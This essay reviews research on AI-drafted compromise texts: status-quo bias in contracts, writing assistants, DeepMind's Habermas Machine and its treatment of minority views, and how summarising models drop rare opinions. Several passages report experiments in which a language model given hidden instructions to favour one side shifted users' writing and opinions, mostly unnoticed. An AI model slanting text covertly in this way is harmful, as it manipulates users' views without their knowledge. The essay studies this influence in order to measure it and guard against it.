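The closest evidence on the wording of compromise texts comes from contract law. When a contract leaves a point open, a court fills the gap with a default rule. Lawyers and economists who studied these rules had assumed that the default does not change what people want. On this view, a buyer who prefers Tuesday deliveries would prefer them whether the default delivery day is Tuesday or Wednesday.

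Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, tested that assumption with controlled experiments on clauses covering consequential damages (the knock-on losses from a broken contract), whether a party is excused when performance becomes impossible, and lawyers' fees. He concluded that a term becomes more desirable when it is the default, and competing terms become less so. The explanations he considers include loss aversion (a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases) and the wish to avoid regret, since a negotiator who replaces the standard clause will feel responsible if the new one turns out badly.

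In *Switching the Default Rule*, Sunstein (2002) reports a similar pattern in a survey of law students, who valued a right to holiday time more when the rules had initially given it to them.

Korobkin discusses several objections to his own experiments, including his choice of subjects and his exclusive use of agents, people who bargain on someone else's behalf. The use of agents is an advantage for applying his work to diplomacy, since diplomats are agents too. His results give little support to the idea that a representative would judge a clause more coolly than the client would.

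Unlike a mediator's draft, however, a default rule applies if the parties do nothing. If the river towns do nothing, they keep the old permits, so a preference for the status quo might lead Arden to keep its 10 units and reject the draft. The draft can benefit from that preference only once people see it as the status quo. That can take years, as it did with the Law of the Sea texts, or perhaps only an afternoon if everyone starts referring to "clause 4".

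Korobkin suggests two ways for lawmakers to reduce the bias. They can tailor the default to the particular parties, or have courts refuse to enforce a contract until the parties have settled the point themselves. A mediator can do something like the second by leaving blanks for contested figures, as Vantage Partners recommend. This works for "each upstream town may draw ___ units", but the mediator still has to choose words to describe the problem in an opening sentence.

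### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, which offered to continue their text about a second and a half after they stopped typing. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad. Writers could accept the suggestions word by word, ignore them or ask for new ones.

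Independent judges then rated each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since writers took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote 63% without any help. The effect was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but still clear among those who took four to six minutes to write about five sentences.

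The writers' opinions also shifted, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, compared with 0.5 for their texts. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

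In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of 1,291 of those sessions and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying what they had typed. The logs show that the assistant shaped which issues people wrote about. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text of the people who used it. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it. Even counting only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

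Part of that link must come from the writers' influence on the assistant, because it continued whatever they had begun. If someone was already writing about addiction, the suggestions would be about addiction too. But Jakesch and colleagues had assigned the assistants at random, so the writers' own interests can't explain why the two groups wrote about different topics.

The interviews show how this happened. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" and otherwise kept the assistant's framing. People who disliked a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the assistant had still chosen their subject. Participants generally felt in control because they could change anything. A council that amends a mediator's draft line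 by line could also feel in control, even if it never asks why the draft has no clause on the wells.

A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in March 2026, extended the work to more political questions, such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. In two experiments with more than 2,500 people, those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

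PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* adds that the shift was larger than when people read the same arguments as a list. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Those users chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so their result is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups. But it fits what Bhat's interviewees said about suggestions they had turned down.

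A slant in wording can also have effects its designer did not intend. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?* reports on research in which an AI assistant's suggestions changed how people described a female job candidate. Participants became less likely to say they would enjoy working with her, which resembles the known penalty for women who seem assertive.

Warnings have a mixed record. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried a disclaimer like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, but people remained about as easy to sway, Science News reports. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an overview of values attributed to the AI before writing relied less on its autocomplete suggestions. But most of the suggestions were neutral towards those values, so the overview may have made people suspicious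 of harmless text. Relying less on suggestions also may not protect people from their influence, if those who accept none of them can still change their minds.

### How far the results carry over to compromise drafts

The assistants in these experiments were much more one-sided than a mediator would usually be. Raters found that 86% of the complete sentences suggested by Jakesch's assistant supported its assigned side. A compromise draft has to include opposing positions, and its slant may consist of small word choices, such as saying that one party "needs" something while another "asks" for it. Bhat and colleagues say their strongest conclusions concern openly opinionated systems. I therefore expect a mediator's draft to have a smaller effect, but one that is harder to spot, since few people noticed the slant even in these one-sided assistants.

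The essay writers also had little at stake and probably no fixed position. A town negotiating over its water knows roughly what it needs, and Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments suggest that thinking hard about a target can cancel the influence of a proposed number. Citizens who help write a joint statement on an unfamiliar question are much more like the essay writers, so they are probably easier to influence than the town.

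Advisers can help with the practical side by noticing missing issues and quickly writing replacement clauses. But if the four upstream towns have lawyers and Eastmouth has only its clerk, the lawyers will correct the ways the draft disadvantages the upstream towns and leave the rest.

The right to refuse limits how far a first draft can shift the outcome. The towns can accept an ordinary draw of 10.625 to 12.5 units, so a draft that proposes a figure outside that range should fail, however persuasive it is. Within the range, any figure is better than no agreement, so a threat to refuse is less believable and the first figure can have more influence. The wording can have even more, because hardly anyone would give up a good water deal over the word "ask".

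### An experiment on a mediator's first draft

A direct test would vary the first draft at random and keep everything else the same. Groups of five people could play the river towns, with private instructions about what each town needs and the option of walking away. Half the groups would receive an AI mediator's draft with an ordinary draw of 11 units, and half the same draft with 12.2. The researchers could then calculate how much of the difference survives:

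anchoring index = (average final figure after the high draft − average final figure after the low draft) / (high figure − low figure)

If the groups settled on averages of 11.9 and 11.4, the index would be 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. An index of 0 would mean that the first figure had no effect on the average settlement, and an index of 1 would mean that the whole difference remained. The researchers would also have to report how many groups failed to agree, because if the most cautious Eastmouths quit over the higher figure, the remaining groups would make 12.2 look more acceptable than it was.

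The same design can test the effect of wording. Half the groups could get an opening sentence that describes the upstream towns as having a "need", and the other half a sentence that describes Eastmouth that way. Readers who don't know which group got which sentence would judge the final texts. To test the effect of the list of issues, researchers could have the mediator leave out the salt in the wells and count how often the groups added it back.

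Another comparison would help to separate anchoring from the effort of editing. Some groups would edit the draft, while others would read it, put it away and write their own text. If reading 12.2 still led the second set of groups to write higher figures, the effort of editing could not be the reason.

The researchers could also test whether it helps parties to decide what they would accept before they see the draft. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), a study of reasoning with AI help, included a condition in which the AI panel stayed hidden until participants had submitted a position and an outline of three to five points, which they then had to compare with the AI's. An AI mediator already collects positions before it drafts, but Eastmouth may request "at least 50 units" in its letter without having decided what it would accept in an ordinary summer. The mediator could ask each town to record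 that privately before opening the draft.

Such a study would need many people because each group produces only one text. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.42, the researchers would need about 90 groups per draft, or 900 people in all. Petrowsky and colleagues found an effect half that size for going first in talks with three or more issues, and detecting it would take about 3,600 people.

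Organisers who already use an AI mediator could run a cheaper test of the first draft's influence. They could generate several drafts from the same positions, give each group one at random, and check whether each group's final text resembles its own draft more than the other groups' drafts.

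## How the Habermas Machine writes group statements and how fairly it treated minorities

The experiments on first drafts used scripted sellers and opinionated writing assistants, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to an AI mediator. Google DeepMind tested an actual AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes trials with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom that tested whether people would prefer the machine's statements to a human mediator's, and whether it would favour the larger side in a divided group.

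### From five opinions to one statement

Groups usually had five members, who dealt only with the machine and never with one another. They covered three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through the same steps:

1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. One language model, the generative model, receives all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
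3. The preference predictor estimates how each participant would rank the 16. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the estimated rankings. The system repeats this and the previous step until it has several winners, normally four.
4. The participants rate and rank those statements, and the same voting rule picks one from their real rankings.
5. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The generative model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write new candidates, and the predictor helps to choose among them as before.
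6. The participants rank the revised statements, then say whether they prefer the new winner or the old one.

Each stage therefore has two elections, a simulated one and a real one. The simulated election picks each of four statements from 16 candidates, so participants vote on only four of the 64 drafts. If the predictor wrongly scores a draft as unpopular, no human reads it or votes on it.

### Training the two models

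Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The generative model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to *habermas machine*, an explainer that draws on the paper's supplementary materials, DeepMind trained the generative model in three rounds. In each round, new participants rated the model's statements, and the developers kept statements with an average quality score above 5 out of 7 as examples for the next version. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

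The preference predictor is much smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. Its training data were participants' rankings, which the developers broke up into pairs: this person preferred statement A to statement B. The model gives each statement a score *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the model until its scores assign high probabilities to the choices people made. The predictor scores a first-round candidate using only the question, the candidate and one participant's opinion, so it has very little information about someone who writes a single vague sentence.

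Tessler and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to measure how much each one mattered. They compared the full system with versions that lacked the simulated election, the generative model's special training, or both. In their 2026 paper, they report that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed. Choosing well among drafts mattered more than training the model that wrote them, so the results depend heavily on how accurately the predictor represents each participant's preferences.

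*habermas machine* recounts one ablation session, on compulsory voting. The full system's statement won the first vote. It leaned against compulsion and proposed that the government spend money on other ways to raise turnout, an idea none of the participants had suggested. After the critiques, a statement from the version without a simulated election won, with only minor changes. Four of the five people ended up opposing fines for non-voters. The fifth dropped out partway through and remained a dissenter.

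DeepMind also tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general model with no special training for the task, could predict people's rankings. It did better than chance but clearly worse than the small predictor. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, so the comparison is better evidence that training on real rankings helps than that current models are limited.

### What the trials found

| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
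| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine against human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Full procedure, three cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | 64–68% preferred the revised statement to the first one |
| Revision with and without the critiques | 245 in 50 groups | Groups ranked statements higher when the machine had the critiques |
| Reading one another's opinions, no mediator | 372 in 75 groups | No change in agreement |
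| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK population | Endorsement and agreement similar to the other trials |

In the comparison with humans, one randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator. The mediators received instructions and a bonus for every statement that the group preferred, but they weren't professionals and had no critique round. Participants preferred the machine's statements by a modest 56% to 44%. Those statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it.

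The researchers then asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than an amateur's, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. These two questions come closest to fair representation, though in the article's summary the researchers mention higher ratings for "perceived fairness".

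Tessler and colleagues measured division by having participants rate a position such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the session, then taking the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed. A unanimous group scores 100 points, a group split four to one scores 60, and one split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

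Just reading other people's opinions had no such effect. Opinions did converge in a similar way in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a good shared draft brings people together whoever writes it.

For the citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation recruited people who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for three weekly sessions in 2023, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. All the groups discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them, but views on Brexit didn't move. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support also rose for encouraging national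 pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, though the evidence for these shifts was weaker.

Those shifts could mean that people reasoned their way to similar conclusions, or that the model pushed them all the same way. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link (coefficient 0.11, standard error 0.07). The estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. A slant of about the same strength in every group's statements would also be hard to detect this way.

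### Measuring how much weight the minority got

In this study, a person held a minority view if their rating fell on the less popular side of neutral within their own group. Someone with a nationally popular opinion could therefore be in the minority in a group of five. The analysis does not cover demographic minorities, such as ethnic groups or speakers of a regional dialect.

Like Knapp, the researchers turned each text into a vector, also called an embedding, which in this case had 768 numbers. For every question they embedded a sentence in favour ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a sentence against, then drew a line between the two. A text's position score is the point where it falls along that line. If *n* is the vector for the negative sentence and *a* the vector for the affirmative one, one can write the score of a text *x* as

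(*x* − *n*)·(*a* − *n*) / |*a* − *n*|²

which equals 0 for the negative sentence and 1 for the affirmative one.

The next step was to treat each group statement as a blend of the two camps:

statement's score = *w* × minority's score + (1 − *w*) × majority's score

Suppose four people score 0.8 and one dissenter scores 0.3. If the statement scores 0.7, *w* is 0.2, which matches the dissenter's share of the group. If it scores 0.62, *w* is 0.36, nearly twice that share. The researchers estimated the weights by regression over many groups, separately for each kind of split, and averaged the results.

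Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision then moves towards the minority's view. If so, the critique round would be the main protection for dissenters, and the result would depend on their writing critiques.

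The position scores are rough. Their correlation with participants' own ratings was 0.64, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. They also reduce every opinion to a point between yes and no, so a participant who wants votes at 16 only in local elections looks like a moderate, even though her position is distinct.

A more serious problem is that the scores measure similarity, and a text can resemble an opinion without conceding anything to it. Take a statement on the voting age for a group with one opponent:

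> Some of us worry that 16-year-olds have little experience of life and are easily influenced, and we take that worry seriously. We support lowering the voting age to 16.

More than half of the statement's words describe the opponent's reasons, which probably moves the score towards her side, but the position it takes on the question is still entirely the majority's. A weight of 0.36 is decent evidence that a statement covers minority views, but it is not evidence that the majority gave anything up.

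In 2026 Tessler and colleagues similarly called the measure imperfect because common ground is often a new idea rather than a blend of the old ones. For example, the proposal to raise turnout without compulsion may have been a real concession to people who worry about low turnout, but the embedding would not reliably capture it.

### Why opinions still moved towards the majority

About 77% of rounds in the main trials began with a disagreement. The majority grew in 29–32% of those rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20–26%. If people had changed sides at random, majorities would have shrunk more often than they grew, because they have more members to lose. Ratings also moved toward the majority's position. In the first cohort, the odds that a participant would rate it more highly were about 1.7 times as great after the session as before.

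This seems to conflict with a text that gives minorities extra weight. Part of the explanation is that such a text can still fall on the majority's side of neutral. Suppose four people are at +2 and one is at −0.5, where 0 is neutral. A statement that gives the dissenter a weight of 0.36 falls at 0.64 × 2 − 0.36 × 0.5, or +1.1. If everybody moves halfway to it, the four end at +1.55 and the dissenter at +0.3. The whole group is now on the majority's side, even though the dissenter's weight in the statement was nearly double her one-fifth share.

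But in this example the group's average falls from 1.5 to 1.3, towards the dissenter, whereas in the trials it moved towards the majority. People in the trials were probably responding to something besides the statement's position. A dissenter who reads a statement written as "we" learns that most of the group disagrees with her, and some people follow a majority once they know about it. Or the majority may have had more persuasive reasons.

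Tessler and colleagues tested whether people who read more statements leaning towards the majority's view moved further towards it. They found no link and concluded that the content of the statements, rather than repeated exposure to the majority's view, had caused the change. The estimate was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, which is weak support for such a definite conclusion.

The drift was fair to the dissenters if better arguments changed their minds, but it is more troubling if they gave way because they were outnumbered. Participants said in surveys that they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is only partly reassuring, because people may not notice when they are being influenced. Most of the people who wrote with Jakesch's opinionated assistant didn't notice its slant.

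### Where unfairness can enter

The minority analysis covers the statements the system produced. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues consider what could go wrong in the steps that lead to those statements, when the system generates candidates, predicts rankings and aggregates the rankings.

The 2024 system did nothing to vary the candidate statements beyond preventing the generative model from proposing exactly the same one twice. Sixteen drafts could therefore all support letting people vote at 16 and differ in little more than wording. Developers could use position scores to check how wide a range of views the drafts cover before anyone votes.

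Errors in prediction are harder to see, because every participant has one vote in the simulated election but that vote is only a prediction. Suppose the predictor correctly identifies which of two drafts a river town prefers 80% of the time for the upstream towns and 55% of the time for Eastmouth, whose clerk writes short letters. A correct prediction adds a vote to the draft the town prefers, and a wrong one adds a vote to the other draft. If the prediction is right with probability *p*, the town's preferred draft gains a net 2*p* − 1 votes on average, which is 0.6 for each upstream town and 0.1 for Eastmouth. Eastmouth therefore has a sixth of each upstream town's influence, even though the count gives every town one vote.

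These accuracy figures are invented, but there is reason to expect accuracy to vary somewhat between groups, because people over 65 were underrepresented in the training sample. The system performed equally well with the representative sample of 200, but Tessler and colleagues say that only targeted tests could confirm that it works for each subgroup.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) offers indirect evidence from general reward models, which developers use to score chatbot answers. The researchers had these models score possible answers to survey questions and compared the scores with the opinions of different demographic groups. The scores matched some groups' opinions better than others', and the groups ranked in much the same order for every model. Switching reward models might therefore not help the groups whose opinions matched worst. The Habermas Machine's predictor has an advantage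 over these models because it receives each participant's own opinion. It is most likely to rely on general patterns when that opinion is short or unclear.

Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and having the system ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. Showing the predictions seems especially useful, because Eastmouth's clerk could see that the machine had wrongly predicted which draft she would vote for. The system could also use a range of possible preferences for each person instead of a single best guess. None of these remedies helps much if the system makes a wrong prediction with high confidence and the participant doesn't check it.

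The aggregation rule is the easiest part to inspect and change. Designers could, for example, choose one that gives minorities more weight. The Habermas Machine's 2022 predecessor added up predicted strengths of agreement, which gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they like or dislike a draft. The Habermas Machine counts rankings instead, which removes that reason, but participants can still misstate their opinions in the text they submit.

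### What endorsement leaves out

Most of the evidence that the system works is about whether people accept its statements. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues tested the predecessor system by secretly building statements from only some members' opinions. The members they left out were more likely to dissent, so a mediator that ignored a minority entirely would lose approval. It's less clear that approval would reveal a subtler bias.

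The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised another doubt in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. They argue that participants may have rated the process highly because they thought it was objective, and that they may have thought so because they misunderstood its design. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, which could also have lowered their ratings, since many people distrust algorithms. An experiment could test how this knowledge affected ratings by showing everyone the same statement and telling half of them that a person wrote it.

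Other critics object to the aim of agreement itself. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the procedure cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe, who says that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a statement such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The system can produce such a statement, but it selects drafts by predicted preference, so it will choose an accurate record of the disagreement only if it predicts that participants will rank that record above a text that plays the disagreement down.

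Palomo Hernández also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, because it maximises average approval. That describes the 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine, which aggregates rankings. His criticism of how the questions were chosen applies to both. The researchers wrote 175 example questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 questions from them, and removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. One of the examples asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which implies that they have already gone up. Even if a mediator treats every answer fairly, a slanted question can still bias the group statement. Organisers could avoid this by letting the participants write the questions, which the system allows.

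Participants also had little at stake, since they received the same pay whatever the statement said and no law or budget depended on it. Researchers therefore couldn't measure how much anyone gained compared with having no agreement. If the river towns used the system, Eastmouth would have a reason to claim it needed 60 units of water instead of 50, and the upstream towns would have a reason to inflate their demands too. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people give sincere opinions, and that repeat users may learn to manipulate it. They leave open whether participants would act in good faith with real political stakes.

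In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who never meet aren't deliberating. He argues that friction between people helps them understand one another's values, and he points out that the trials did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents. The developers say that private mediation protects people from social pressure and from whoever talks most. The trials don't settle this disagreement, because participants without a mediator only read and rated one another's opinions, so the researchers never compared the machine with a real conversation.

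*Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford experiment, tested an AI system that wrote consensus statements for participants to vote on between rounds of discussion and suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the effect was strongest among those who started with the most extreme views.

We can also learn little about a town of thousands from groups of five. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements ten at a time until one remains. Residents could inspect the text at every level, an advantage over a single enormous summary. But a view held by one person at each table would reach the final statement only if it was kept in all three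 rounds of drafting.

### Later projects

The developers have published the questions and the human feedback data, so other researchers can check parts of the work, for example by repeating the minority analysis with a different embedding model. Projects in 2026 have mostly extended the idea rather than checked the original work.

Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million British trial of AI-assisted deliberation with councils in Camden and South Staffordshire. More than 1,200 Camden residents took part in its first phase, on adult social care. The trial uses different tools from the Habermas Machine, so it won't directly confirm or refute that system's results, but its participants are discussing a service their own council provides.

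*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents replace the human participants. Bakker, who helped to lead the 2024 study, is a co-author. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins deliberations on the user's behalf. Any agent can add a candidate statement if an important position seems to be missing, which addresses the lack of variety in the original system's drafts. The agents rank the statements, the Schulze method determines the winner, and users can correct what their agents wrote. By late May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

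The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between opinions in the same deliberation. It was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote equally similar opinions, and agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive ones.

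Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who did them may already have held more unusual views. Still, the most likely explanation is that an agent with no specific information about its user's view writes what its model would have written anyway. A dissenter who relies on such an agent could have her view left out before the drafting begins.

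## Which views are lost when a model condenses many contributions

The Habermas Machine's groups usually had five members, so even a lone dissenter wrote about a fifth of the model's input. A public consultation can bring in thousands of contributions. A mediator that condenses them to a page must cut nearly everything, and rare views are the most likely to be left out.

### How a view drops out

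Suppose the river towns invite residents to write to the mediator, and 1,000 people send 65 words each. The mediator has to condense these 65,000 words into 500. Ten of the letters come from farmers whose cattle drink at a ford that dries up when the flow falls below 45 units. A strictly proportional summary would give the farmers five words. A sentence about the ford takes about 15, so the mediator has to give the farmers three times their share or leave them out.

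The mediator also has to decide which points matter. How often a point comes up is the most obvious clue, but it shows popularity rather than potential harm. For example, six hundred people may ask for permission to water their gardens, but a dry ford may do more harm than brown lawns.

Even if a summary mentions the farmers, it may omit their reason. Their letters resemble others about fish and swimming, and "Some residents are concerned about low flow" covers them all. The sentence is true, but readers won't learn from it that the farmers need 45 units. Language models seem prone to this kind of generality. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) found in *DOCKET* that when models write their own comments on proposed American regulations, they write broadly and leave out the arguments from lived experience that people bring.

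### A benchmark of 18 models

To measure such losses, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five models wrote 750 summaries from batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

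The researchers used 3,600 of these judgments to train a small language model to predict a person's ratings of a summary from that person's opinion and the summary. They used this automatic judge to score 18 models on batches of 10 to 300 opinions, checking each summary against every opinion in its batch. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall scores ran from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. A difference of 0.125 equals one point on the raters' five-point scale, so the best model beat the worst by a little over half a point on the raters' scale.

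To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed the respondents' lives. They identified these views in two ways.

One way to identify people with minority opinions was to ask them whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes counted as self-identified minorities. On tariffs, their opinions scored up to 0.08 lower for representation than everyone else's, which is almost two-thirds of a point on the raters' scale. On the open question about AI, the gap was about 0.02.

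The other way was to look for unusual texts. The researchers turned each opinion into an embedding, then grouped the opinions on tariffs by stance and those on AI by topic. Within each group they calculated a local outlier factor, which is the average density of opinions around a text's 20 nearest neighbours divided by the density around the text itself. A value well above 1 means that the text sits apart from the rest. They classed the top 10% in each group as semantic outliers, and these opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI.

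Randomly chosen groups differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps don't come from comparing a small group with a large one. The outlier test on all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each, found an average gap of 0.036. This varied only from 0.031 to 0.040 between models, so choosing a different model would hardly have helped the outliers.

These averages may hide large individual losses. If an opinion scores 0.6 when the summary mentions it and 0.4 when it doesn't, a gap of 0.04 means the summary omitted an extra 20 of every 100 minority opinions. The same gap could also arise if the summary expressed every minority opinion slightly less precisely.

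### Feeling unusual and writing something unusual

Few people belonged to both kinds of minority. Of the people in at least one, 9% were in both on tariffs and about 10% on AI. Based on the published figures, the overlap on tariffs seems to have been about 18 people, compared with about 12 expected for random groups of the same sizes.

This is because the two methods measure different things. People judge whether they are unusual without seeing the other answers. One self-identified dissenter wrote that the effect of the tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which is close to what many others wrote. Another person argued that tariffs restart useful conversations about race. Hardly anyone else made that argument, but this person did not feel part of a minority.

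The opinions of self-identified minorities and outliers may also get lost for different reasons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that self-identified minorities write with less confidence or clarity, so a model overlooks them more easily, while outliers lose out because models concentrate on the dominant patterns. If that's right, it might help to ask hesitant writers a follow-up question and to search the contributions for rare arguments.

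Both methods can miss someone who holds an unpopular position for ordinary reasons. The outlier method takes its 10% from within each stance, so it doesn't account for how popular the stance is. The other method can miss the person because they may wrongly think that most people agree with them. Both methods could easily miss Eastmouth's residents, who all want a minimum flow and all give the same reason.

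### How far to trust the automatic judge

The automatic judge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings. That is much better than the 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general chatbot in the comparison, but still modest. On representation alone, the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since two people with similar opinions can rate the same summary differently.

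The judge did much worse on two questions outside its training, about phones in schools and flexible work. Its correlations on these were 0.05 for informativeness, 0.20 for representation and 0.23 for policy approval. This weakness matters less for the minority results, because tariffs and AI were among the ten training questions. It would matter a great deal if a town used the judge to check a summary on a topic it wasn't trained on, such as river permits.

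The judge can detect a gap of 0.04 because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of opinions, but a systematic error would remain. The judge learned mostly from common opinions, so it may fail to recognise a rare one when the summary paraphrases it, and count it as missing when a human reader would not. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out, because those groups consisted mostly of common opinions. All 4,500 human raters also wrote down their own views, so the researchers could check whether raters with unusual views gave lower scores too.

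Zhu and colleagues found no meaningful effect of the order in which opinions were listed. They tested two models, GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen model, on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, and no part of the list did consistently better or worse. Their introduction needs correcting because it includes order bias among the problems they identified. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also cites the study as evidence that summaries are sensitive to the order of the input, despite this result.

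### Fifty debates in the European Parliament

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found that order mattered a great deal when five models summarised 50 debates from 2005 and 2006. The debates contained 1,242 speeches, or about 25 each.

The researchers first needed a measure that could detect when a summary left out a speaker. In their invented example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. A standard similarity score was 0.71 for a summary that left Ringo out and only 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase. The researchers therefore had a separate model read each summary and extract the views attributed to each speaker, then compared the result with the original speech. Three experts checked 30 of these extractions and judged 96% of them correct.

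Most models underrepresented the middle of the debate when they summarised the whole transcript at once. The two Claude models gave more coverage to people who spoke early. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, both small open models, gave more coverage to the last speakers and left out many of those in the middle. GPT-5 covered all parts of the debate almost evenly.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this pattern, and it made GPT-5 worse overall. The published regression implies that the score of a speaker halfway through the debate fell from 0.42 to 0.28, perhaps because mentioning everyone briefly leaves little room for their arguments.

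Hierarchical summarisation worked better. In the simpler version, the model summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position, argument and proposal, and then combines the results. The longer version adds a step in which the model collects all the positions, all the arguments and so on before it writes the final summary. The regression predicts these scores for the first speaker, one halfway through and the last:

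| Model | Whole transcript at once | Speech by speech | Speech by speech, then by theme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |

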